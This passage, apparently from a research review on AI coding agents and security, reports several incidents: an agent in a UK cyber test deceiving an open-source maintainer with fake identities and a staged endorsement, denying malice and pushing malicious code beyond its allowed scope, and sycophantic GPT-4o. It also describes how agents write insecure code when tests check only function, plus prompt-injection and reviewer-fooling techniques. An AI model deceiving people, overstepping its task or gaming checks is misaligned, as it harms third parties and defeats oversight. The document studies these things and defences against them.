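| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

The newer models did no better than the best earlier one. The improvement is among open models, since DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the newer group, performed about as well as the commercial models. GPT-5.4-mini's figure in the last column is low partly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions. The questions have been public since early 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make their rates look too low.

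How often an invented name recurs matters more to an attacker than the overall rate of invention. In the earlier study, 81% of the invented names each came from only one model. Churilov found 104 names that all five of his models invented. They make up under 5% of the 2,282 different names in his results but 42% of all mentions of invented packages. He put each question to each model once, so the repeats came from different questions or different models. Such repeats help an attacker, who can't know exactly what a victim will ask. Churilov estimates that a search on the scale of his own would cost about $1,160.

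Attackers don't seem to be rushing to register these names. Roughly six months later, 25 of the 2,282 names (about 1%) had been registered. One of the 25 had carried malware, but Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of the others. His list of 104 names was accidentally public for most of that time, yet only one of them was registered. At least 23 other package names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it. The attack therefore works in principle and somebody may already be trying it, but these figures don't show that it has harmed anyone.

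How often models invent packages also depends on the request. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested coding models that people run on their own computers. The models named invented packages in 0–10% of answers to routine requests and in 40–73% of answers to requests designed to elicit them. These rates aren't comparable with Churilov's, because half of the packages counted as invented were existing low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects.

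There is little sign of human judgement errors here. Churilov suggests that models learn informal names from tutorials, or apply a naming convention where it doesn't hold. For example, Python programs refer to the image library Pillow as "PIL", so "pil" is a natural guess at the package's name. The models learned such patterns from text that people wrote, but that text could be entirely correct. Attackers have long registered misspelled package names to exploit people's typing mistakes. Slopsquatting exploits models' mistakes in the same way, by registering package names that models make up.

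### How often generated code has security flaws

Measured rates of flawed code vary widely because researchers count different things. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 AI-attributed files on GitHub. Of these files, 12.1% had at least one detectable weakness, and Python files had the highest rates. The sample is close to real use, but the 12.1% figure means little without the rate for similar files that people wrote.

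In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested six coding agents on 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. They removed the code that had contained the flaw, and sometimes much of the project around it, then asked an agent to write the missing code. The instructions described what the software should do without mentioning security. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it.

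The agents produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but the code also resisted the attack in only 16.4% to 25.1% of tasks. The best result came from Claude Fable 5. A user who checked only that the software worked would have accepted the flaw most of the time.

Every task in the benchmark comes from a place where the original code had a flaw, and Wu and colleagues favoured difficult cases, so the results don't show that three quarters of all AI-written code is insecure. They also can't show whether models write less secure code than people, because the original code would score zero. Controlled trials with developers, described in the previous section, gave mixed results on whether AI assistants make code less secure.

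Sources disagree about whether newer models write more secure code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* also cites Wessling, who found that 45% of samples failed security tests and that newer and larger models did no better. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, cite benchmarks in which newer generations produce fewer flaws, though still some. A fair comparison has to run old and new models on the same tasks, because the choice of tasks can change the rate of flaws more than the choice of model. Wu and colleagues tested only recent models, so their low scores don't show whether models have improved, but they do show that agents from 2026 still miss many serious flaws when nobody mentions security.

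Having a model do more work doesn't reliably make its code more secure. *SoK*, a survey of 149 papers on AI and code, cites evidence that repeatedly asking a model to refine its code can add vulnerabilities. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 took the fewest steps per task and produced the most secure code.

### Copied habits or missing context

Some flaws are direct copies of human mistakes. Security experts examined 20 failed attempts by each agent for Wu and colleagues and found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the flaw. Claude Fable 5 copied such code word for word more often than any other agent. These agents had learned specific flawed programs written by people, which is different from learning a general tendency to be careless. An attacker can still take advantage of this by trying an old, published attack on new software.

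Agents also copy flaws from the project they are working on. Sun and colleagues tested this with 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. In both tasks of a pair, the agent had to write the same missing code, but similar code elsewhere in the project was safe in one and flawed in the other. For instance, the flawed version might store a value without first checking that it fits into the available memory.

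All five agents wrote secure code less often when the similar code was flawed. The average drop was 35.4 percentage points, and the largest was GPT-5.6 Sol's, from 91% to 42%. In a second experiment, agents built web applications beside finished ones that they didn't need to read. Compared with having no finished applications present, flawed ones lowered the share of correct and secure new applications by 3.4 points on average, while secure ones raised it by 4.4 points.

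Only the security of the surrounding code differed, so it must have caused the change. Flawed code did harm and secure code helped, so the agents follow the local pattern rather than favouring bad code. Following the local pattern is often what a programmer wants. Flawed code did less harm when the agents were told to be careful with existing code than when they were told to follow the project's style, but secure code also helped less. The agents seem to have relied less on all existing code, rather than only on the bad examples.

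When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own flawed code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When the researchers instead asked them to explain the code, their explanation in 76.5% of cases was that they had followed another part of the project. These explanations are weaker evidence than the experiment.

A single sentence from the user can also make a large difference. Wu and colleagues repeated their tests with four agents after adding a request for secure code without plausible vulnerabilities.

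| Agent's model | Works | Works and is secure | Works and is secure, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

For three of the four, a lack of skill can't explain many of the flaws, because the same model avoided them when reminded. This resembles a contractor doing only the work the client will check, but training may produce the behaviour without any human carelessness to imitate. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers reward agents for passing tests, and that most tests check only whether the software works.

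Other flaws persisted, and missing context explains them better. Without the reminder, the agents did best on memory safety, where the necessary checks are close to the code being written, and 34.3% of attempts were both working and secure. The agents did worst when the defence depended on an unstated rule, such as which data a reply may reveal (0.7%) or which internal addresses a server must refuse to contact (2.4%). Both rates remained among the lowest even with the reminder. A programmer at the company might know these rules or ask a colleague, but the agents had no way to ask anyone.

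Neither study gave people the same tasks, so the experiments don't show whether people would be swayed as much as the models were. Some similarity is plausible, because human programmers also copy neighbouring code and overlook unstated rules.

### What approval rates show

A coding agent can also do harm by running a dangerous command, and developers often rely on the user to stop it. Claude Code has traditionally asked users for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

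A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, five of them harmful. A careful user refuses all five, plus 25 harmless ones because she would rather do those steps differently. A careless user approves all five and refuses 30 harmless ones because he clicked the wrong button or changed his mind. Both approve 97%. In general:

approval rate = (1 − h) · a_safe + h · a_harmful

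Here h is the share of requests that are harmful, and a_safe and a_harmful are the approval rates for harmless and harmful requests. If h is 0.005, switching from refusing every harmful request to approving every one raises the overall approval rate by only half a percentage point.

Anthropic ran an experiment to measure a_harmful, the rate at which people approve harmful commands. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company to do coding work. Partway through each session, the experiment replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that could not actually run. Only 143 testers refused it, so a_harmful was about 86%. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

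This is much better evidence of inattention than the 97%. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, and they knew they were in a study, though not what it measured. Some may have read the command and assumed it couldn't do any harm in a test environment. People with valuable files at risk would probably refuse more often. Anthropic also published the result to argue for a feature that replaces most of these prompts with an automated check.

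The fall from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, but it could partly reflect who reached the later prompts. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts in the same time, so the group that saw 50 or more may contain more people who never read them. Randomly assigning testers to see the dangerous command after either five or 50 prompts would separate the two explanations.

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the agent's plans for whole tasks, a higher rate than for single commands. Plans may be wrong more often than single commands, and people can reject them for reasons unrelated to safety. Still, the difference suggests that users pay attention when a decision clearly affects the result they want. A permission prompt usually interrupts their work to get approval for a step they have no reason to doubt.

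Some harmful actions get past manual approval in real sessions. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, this isn't the rate in ordinary use. It also doesn't measure how many harmful actions users refused to approve.

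Experienced users give AI agents more control than new users do. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study of usage from February 2026. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% versus 5%. Some of them may have stopped approving every step and instead watched the agent, stepping in when something looked wrong. That can be a sensible way to use limited attention if the harm is visible in time and reversible. The difference in approvals may also arise because people who dislike giving an agent freedom stop using it long before their 750th session.

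Others avoid the prompts through their settings. In June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which is nearly the same as allowing everything, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that people still see, and leaves out many decisions by the users who most wanted to avoid prompts.

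## Incident reports

Approval logs record how often people click "yes" but rarely why. After a public failure, the organisation responsible sometimes publishes a detailed account. Three of these accounts are relevant to the claims about human shortcuts, and the clearest involves no attacker.

### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version praised almost any idea, and according to VentureBeat (2025) it supported delusions and destructive plans. By Sunday 27 April, complaints and usage data had led OpenAI to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

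OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

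An invented example shows how an extra signal could do this. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while a signal based on users' clicks scores the flattering one 3 points higher. If the clicks get 20% of the weight, the honest answer leads by 0.2 points (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3). At 30%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, so this small change in weight reverses which answer training rewards.

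OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its standard tests of behaviour gave good results, but none of those it required before a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because a small group of users had tried the new version and seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on the same kind of clicks that OpenAI had added to the training. Users will probably approve of a fault in such a trial if users approved of it in training, so the trial had little chance of exposing it.

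Users liked the model in the trial but complained after the release. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter account, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A person can enjoy one flattering answer and still be tired of flattery after a few days. The complaints may also have come from different people than those who liked the model in the trial.

This is the best real-world evidence that rewarding users' approval can make a model more sycophantic. It happened in a widely used product, during the stage of training that mattered less than expected in the small models Yang and colleagues studied. But the update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI's "early assessment" is that each change may have contributed. OpenAI does not compare models trained with and without the new signal from users' clicks, so we don't know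 how much that signal contributed.

A rival explanation is that the system prompt caused the flattery. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt, compared it with the one in use after the rollback, and found differences that could explain the flattery. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI had rewritten the prompt on the Sunday as a stopgap, so the two versions would have differed whatever the cause.

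The GPT-4o episode supports the claim that training can exploit a human weakness, here people's liking for agreement. It doesn't show that the model had the same weakness, and OpenAI reported no security failure.

### An email written for an assistant

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) described an attack on ChatGPT that outside security researchers had reported in 2025. The attacker's message read like routine office correspondence about a reorganisation, with a short list of ordinary tasks. It also claimed that the reader's AI assistant had permission to collect an employee's personal details and submit them to a supposed compliance system. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails.

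OpenAI presents this as a sign that prompt injection increasingly resembles social engineering. An early attack could be as simple as adding instructions for AI agents to a Wikipedia article. As models became better at ignoring such instructions, attackers began to surround the instructions with plausible context. That context also makes attacks harder to filter, because a filter has to recognize a lie, often without the information needed to check it.

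A busy office worker might fall for a similar message, but perhaps for a different reason. The worker might know that permission should come from a manager and not bother to check. ChatGPT may have had no way to check, and may have failed to separate the attacker's instructions from the user's. The email also used a different kind of authority from the one Meincke and colleagues tested, since it claimed permission and they invoked a famous AI expert.

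The user's request probably helped the attacker. The user had asked ChatGPT to read and check every source that could supply information about a process for new employees, and the email appeared to offer such a source. The attack might have succeeded much less often if the user had asked for a short summary of the inbox.

OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts the 50% success rate is based on. If there were ten, five successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 81%. There is also no control, such as the same email without the claim of permission, so the rate doesn't show how much the claim contributed.

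OpenAI says that most attacks of this kind it knows about fail because ChatGPT refuses. It gives no figures for this either, and reports no actual data theft through the email. The case shows that a message in the style of social engineering could deceive a deployed product, but not whether the model shared the weakness that such messages exploit in people.

### Fake identities in a cyber test

The third case comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, it asked agents to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, says that in 10 of 122 runs the agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

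| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious run, which lasted 34.5 hours, a Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for words connected with the exercise and found a real open-source project unrelated to it. The agent planned to add malicious code to the project and wait for an automatic update to carry the code into the simulated network, but the project had no such link to the network. The plan also required approval from a maintainer, who decides which changes go into the project.

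The agent hid the malicious code behind a working bug fix and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept the change. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) adds that the agent studied past activity to estimate when the maintainer would be online. A member of the public tested the code in an isolated environment and warned that it was malicious. The agent denied this, rewrote the record of its changes, and used a second account to post that an independent reader had found nothing wrong. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

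AISI had made the conditions deliberately permissive. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous activity. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or what they were allowed to do online, and no system monitored the runs in real time. In the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, an error in the prompt also ruled out the intended way into the network, according to Gooding's *UK Cyber Test*. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but it adds that in some runs agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

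Both developers emphasized these conditions, which OpenAI (2026) says did not reflect ordinary deployment. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions involved outside accounts and servers, and neither was an attempt to persuade anyone. In *AI agents went rogue again*, an Anthropic spokesperson told Scientific American that the field needs stronger shared standards for building and securing test environments. In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) noted that the safeguards on its general-release models had been off.

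The table isn't a fair comparison of the models. The Hacker News points out that AISI's report doesn't establish that the models faced the same conditions. The runs also weren't independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that agents in other runs had left in public.

### Human shortcuts or any available route

The second account is the best evidence that the agent used a human shortcut. Because of social proof, a maintainer may check code less carefully after seeing that another user has checked it. Willison (2026) reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning from AISI's technical report, in which the agent planned to post the endorsement a few minutes after its own denial "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The delay had no technical purpose and could only help by influencing a reader who gives independent opinions more weight.

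The agent also adapted to its target, signing one bug report in Danish for a Danish-speaking maintainer, according to Thubron in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test*. The agent may have been appealing to a shared group, or just trying to make a false identity more believable.

But the agent also planted hidden instructions for AI coding tools, sent the maintainers files under invented names, and left a fake message telling other agents that the change had already been approved. It went through three versions of the malicious code. AISI's explanation is that the agent persistently looked for ways to finish its task, and some of the ways it found involved people.

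In a separate test, Mythos 5 published a malicious package directly to the PyPI registry, and the package ran on 15 real systems. Gooding notes that no human had to review the package first. Mythos 5 seems to have deceived people when it needed their approval and otherwise acted without them.

AISI's later simulations fit this. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated security challenges where they could attack outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or fewer. Some models attempted delivery more often than they tried to influence a human reviewer, so delivery attempts didn't always involve persuasion. When Mythos 5 didn't attempt delivery, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to create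 an account.

The agent tried many routes, and on the one that depended on a person, it used tactics suited to people. It could have done this without understanding this particular maintainer, since fake reviewers are an old trick that a large model's training text must describe many times. Researchers could test whether the agent was following a familiar script or choosing its tactics to suit the target by replacing the maintainer with an automated check that ignores comments, and telling the agent about the change. If the agent then stopped inventing reviewers, it would be choosing its tactics to suit the target.

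The incident also can't show that the tactics work. Persuasion trials have found that models can change people's opinions, but this maintainer had a public warning and rejected the code. Nobody knows what would have happened without the warning. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

### Reasoning that favoured the task

The follow-up investigation also raises the question of whether the model itself reasoned like a biased person. During the incident, Mythos 5 described the real people it was targeting as "personas" in the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning", which in people means judging evidence by whether it leads to the conclusion they want.

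To test this, the researchers went back to the point just before the agent submitted its malicious change. Agents on long tasks often work from a summary of their earlier work, so the researchers edited that summary and let the model continue in a simulation without internet access. They inserted as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. With about four or more, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. But it still attacked in every observed run, even with all 16. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

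The researchers also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. Mythos 5 gave invalid arguments more often than any other model in this comparison, including less capable ones from Anthropic. All of the models' invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

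That one-sidedness looks like bias, but it could also come from the test. The maintainer really was a person, so there were good arguments for that conclusion and little need for bad ones. A fairer test would include targets that really are simulated, and cases where the answer doesn't affect whether the agent can continue. The gap between what Mythos 5 answered and what it did is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on anyone's list of bad arguments.

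Järviniemi and colleagues suspect the cause is training that favours completing tasks, rather than anything in human text. Such training could reward any reasoning that lets the model continue the task. They describe their evidence as relatively indirect because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model.

A reasoning trace from another incident more closely resembles a named shortcut, social proof. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026, one agent noted that attacking outside systems was beyond its intended scope. It then justified its actions by citing a peer's, according to *AI Safety* (2026). The agent might instead have inferred that somebody had permitted the attack. No one had set out to deceive it, but an attacker who could impersonate its peers might be able to exploit either kind of reasoning.

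### Which cases become public

Incidents are reported only if someone notices them. Users could see GPT-4o's flattery for themselves, but AISI discovered its agents' behaviour because security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The Tor connection triggered the alert rather than the deception, so an agent that sent the same messages over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

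Successful deception is particularly easy to miss because the victim doesn't know about it. Suppose agents try to deceive maintainers 100 times and succeed 20 times. If half of the failures are reported but only one of the 20 successes is, the public record will contain 40 failures and one success. The tactic will appear to work about 2% of the time instead of 20%.

Tests are also overrepresented among reported failures, because testers keep full records and sometimes go back through them. AISI reviewed all 122 runs and, by August, had scanned around 40,000 older transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). Few companies are likely to examine their own agents' work so closely. The 122 runs at least provide a denominator, which the GPT-4o and email cases lack. But the rate of 10 in 122 comes from agents that had their filters off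 and were told to break into a network, so it can't be applied to an agent that tidies up code in an office.

Finally, most of what is known comes from organisations with something at stake, so their admissions deserve more trust than their reassurances. OpenAI had little to gain from revealing that it had set aside its own testers' doubts, or AISI from revealing that it had no live monitoring. *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports Anthropic's reassurance that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour in AISI's test immediately. That may be right, but Järviniemi and colleagues note that in an earlier incident at Anthropic, one of the company's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's actions, because the model's faulty reasoning made them look justified.

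AISI and Anthropic also disagree about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The cause could be better training or greater awareness of being tested. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR, an AI evaluation organisation that neither built Mythos 5 nor ran the test.

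## Tests of defences

Two articles from 2026 liken AI agents to people but reach different conclusions. One, from OpenAI, compares an agent to a customer-service employee who can give refunds. Some customers will lie to the employee and some will succeed, so a sensible employer limits how much any one customer can get back. OpenAI advises companies to build the same controls for an agent that they would put on a person in its position.

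In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, an essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Raghavan describe a drive-through worker whose customer asks for a burger and the contents of the cash drawer. The worker hands over only the burger. They attribute this to instincts, social experience and training at work, along with an "interruption reflex" that makes people stop when something feels wrong. They argue that models lack these defences and are therefore "far more gullible than people", and that a model tends to make the decision itself when an unsure worker would ask the manager.

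Both articles expect some attacks to succeed and recommend limiting what an agent can do alone. They disagree about how much a better model would help. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person, though such a model may be too expensive for some uses. According to the essay, nobody knows whether a model can be immune if commands and untrusted text reach it through the same channel. It argues that an agent can have only two of speed, intelligence and security, so a restaurant should use a narrow model that takes food orders and passes anything else to a manager. ChatGPT has a much broader job, so its limits must still let it read unfamiliar web pages and mail.

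The claim about gullibility is stronger than the evidence supports. Dark patterns fooled agents far more often than people in one benchmark and about equally often in another. Claude Code also became suspicious when it read a code comment in which the author boasted of their credentials, which looks a lot like an interruption reflex. People's defences fail too. The essay describes a caller who posed as a police officer and, over a long phone call, persuaded fast-food managers to strip-search employees.

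### Telling the model to ignore the cue

The easiest defence to add is a sentence in the prompt. Shahriar and colleagues tested two versions on a code-review tool, against a simulated attack that combined a prestigious author, a reassuring description and a list of passed checks. The weaker version told the model to ignore such information. The stronger one named each kind and warned that the person submitting the code might have written the information. The table shows how many flaws a model caught without the attack but let through with it.

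| Model | No defence | Weaker instruction | Stronger instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.9% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 97.2% | 87.0% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 92.6% | 83.1% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 88.7% | 87.0% | 67.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 74.7% | 64.3% | 39.0% |
| GPT 5.2 | 33.1% | 17.6% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.5% | 27.1% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.8% | 20.9% | 24.5% |

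The stronger instruction helped GPT 5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a great deal, but it left the open models easy to fool and made Claude Sonnet 4.6 worse. One possible explanation is that the full attack's many reassurances led Claude to check more carefully, and that the instruction to ignore the surrounding text may have removed this effect. The reassuring description alone hid 33.0% of the flaws from Claude, about twice as many as the full attack.

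The test of these instructions used only flawed code, so it couldn't measure false alarms. A warning that contributors may be lying could make a model flag more code, whether flawed or sound, and that would appear in the table as a success.

Instructions that work in one test may also fail in the next. *Trusting the Tool* tested rewording an analysis tool's assurances as claims that the model still had to verify. When the assurances were false, this raised detection from 64% to 82% on the first set of flawed functions. The researchers had used those same functions to pick this strategy as the best of four, so they tested it again on new ones. Detection then rose only from 38% to 45%, a gain that could be due to chance. Another strategy, printing the line of code that each of the tool's notes cited, didn't help even when the line plainly contradicted the note.

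Warnings gave web agents some protection. Cuvin and colleagues added definitions and examples of dark patterns to the prompts of four agents, with an instruction to avoid them. This made the patterns 12% less effective on average. GPT-4o benefited more than most, and the patterns' success rate against it fell from 78.5% to 59.6%. The warning worked best against false urgency and claims of popularity, which are easy to see on the page. It was much less effective against misleading wording, which an agent has to interpret correctly before it can avoid the trap.

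### Removing the cue

One defence is to remove text that could sway the model before it reviews a code change. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested this on the 32 malicious changes that had got past Claude Code or CodeRabbit. Deleting the description of the change restored detection in only 16 of them. Also deleting the commit message (the short note stored with a change) and the code comments restored it in 12 more. The other four pass even without persuasive text, one because its flaw affects only an unusual configuration and three because of the bug in CodeRabbit.

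Deleting the description was enough to stop the attack in 12 of 17 cases for Claude Code but in only 4 of 15 for CodeRabbit. Without the description, either the commit message or the comments could still get an attack past CodeRabbit.

Deleting descriptions has drawbacks that this test didn't measure. All the changes were malicious, so the test couldn't show how many good changes the tools would have rejected without a description. For example, if a programmer removes a safety check because an earlier step now does the same job, the change looks like sabotage without the description. Deletion also removes false descriptions that can give an attacker away, as when Claude Code noticed that a change removed the protection it claimed to add.

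*Trusting the Tool* shows a similar drawback. Removing all of the analysis tool's assurances did not improve detection when the assurances were false, and lowered it by 10 points when they were true. A company that can't tell which assurances are false may therefore reduce detection overall by hiding them all.

In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) reject deleting every comment because earlier studies found that comments help models detect flaws. They tested two alternatives against false comments claiming that code was safe. In the first, a separate model removes only the comments that nobody could verify from the visible code. In the second, the detector analyses a copy of the code without comments in a separate call, then uses that analysis to guide its final verdict. Both worked substantially better than instructions to distrust comments.

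Names are harder to remove than comments. A function name like `validated_length` implies that the code is safe, just as a comment can, but replacing every name with a meaningless label would make the code harder for any reviewer to follow.

### Checking claims in a separate step

Keeping the claims but checking them first avoids some of these losses. *Trusting the Tool*'s final method uses two calls to the model. The first compares each of the analysis tool's notes with the code. The second looks for flaws, given one list of confirmed notes and another of notes that the code contradicts.

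The researchers fixed this method in advance and tested it once, on 300 new pairs of functions. With false assurances, deepseek-chat's detection rate rose from 54% to 66% (95% interval for the gain, 5 to 19 points). With true notes about the relevant operations, its accuracy didn't change. For qwen-plus, detection rose from 78% to 84% with false assurances and fell by 5 points with true notes, but both changes could be due to chance.

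The 12-point gain for deepseek-chat is larger than the harm the defence was meant to repair, since false assurances had lowered detection on the same functions by only about 6 points compared with true notes. The extra gain may come from the test's design. Each false assurance claimed that the code contained the check whose absence caused the flaw, so telling the model that the code contradicts this claim nearly reveals the flaw. Leaving out the contradicted notes helped only half as much on an earlier set of functions, which fits this explanation. A real tool's mistakes may concern harmless parts of the program, and correcting those would reveal less.

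The checking step also introduces errors. When asked to verify notes one by one, deepseek-chat rejected 45% of the true warnings but only 2% of the true assurances. A company could reasonably use the extra checking call only for assurances, since models tend to check warnings anyway.

To protect agents from dark patterns, Cuvin and colleagues had a second model examine each page and flag elements for the agent to avoid. This reduced the patterns' effectiveness by 28.6% on average, more than twice as much as a warning in the prompt. Agents reached the user's goal in 23.4% of tasks with no defence, 42.6% with the warning and 58.3% with the second model. But the second model did worse than the warning against misleading wording, and some agents followed the dark pattern even after reading its advice.

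### More reasoning, and who gets to read it

Longer reasoning is an unreliable defence. It has not clearly protected models from persuasion, and it made one of two web agents fall for dark patterns more often.

Written reasoning can also help an attacker. In Wu and Nita-Rotaru's attack, a coding agent submits flawed code and reads the detector's explanation of what is wrong. It looks for an assumption behind the verdict, such as that a value might be missing, and adds a comment claiming that some outside test has ruled this out. If the detector still flags the code, the agent uses the new explanation to revise the comment, for up to five rounds. The attack hid more than 90% of 125 real-world flaws from each of four detectors, including a model trained specifically to reason about vulnerabilities. But the detectors ran on small or old models, the largest being GPT-4o, so the attack may succeed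 less often against current ones.

Alexopoulos and colleagues measured how much review feedback helps an attacker. For each of the 17 malicious changes that the tools had first rejected and then accepted after revision, they wrote ten new descriptions without looking at any review. The tools accepted at least one of the ten in 7 of the 17 cases, and none of the accepted descriptions passed all five repeat reviews. The comparison favours feedback, because the researchers chose cases where revision had worked, but the gap is large.

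Hiding the reviews from contributors would therefore slow some attackers, but it wouldn't stop those who can run the same tool on a private copy of the project, as anyone can with Claude Code.

Projects could also review each change several times. Claude Code accepted the successful attacks again in 76% of repeat reviews, and CodeRabbit in 66%. If every attack had an independent 76% chance of passing each review, it would pass three in a row 44% of the time. But some attacks pass every time, and an attacker could practise against three reviews as easily as against one.

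### Training models to resist

Developers also train models to recognize manipulation. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, that searches for ways to fool the company's browser agent. OpenAI aims to fix these weaknesses before criminals find them. OpenAI says safety training has stopped most of the attempts that it knows of to steal information from ChatGPT conversations, but it gives no rates.

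Comparisons between finished models suggest that some kinds of training help. In the code-checking tests by Shahriar and colleagues, the open models were about six times as susceptible as the commercial ones to the author's reputation, 2.4 times as susceptible to an earlier verdict, and 1.7 times as susceptible to framing. In AE Studio's test, GPT-6.1-Sol refused every demand for its secret token, while other models gave in. These models differ in size, data and much else, so neither result shows the effect of training against manipulation.

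To find out, a developer would have to test the same model with and without that training, using attacks it had not trained on. The test should also include honest requests that resemble attacks. Otherwise, a model could score perfectly by refusing every message that mentions a deadline, which would make it unusable in an office.

### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

OpenAI combines training with source–sink analysis, a method from ordinary software security. A source is a way for an attacker to influence a system, and a sink is an action that can do harm in the wrong circumstances. An attack needs both, so a defender can put a check between them. A variant of the office email in the section on incident reports shows how this works.

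1. The user asks ChatGPT to go through the day's mail, which includes the attacker's message. The message is the source.
2. The message convinces the model that it should send an employee's name and home address to a "compliance system".
3. The model finds these details in another email and builds a web address that begins with the attacker's site and ends with the details.
4. The model tries to open the address. This is the sink, because a browser sends the whole address to the site, and sites commonly record it, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains.
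5. Before the request leaves, a check called Safe Url examines it. If the request could reveal something from the conversation, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the model to find another way.

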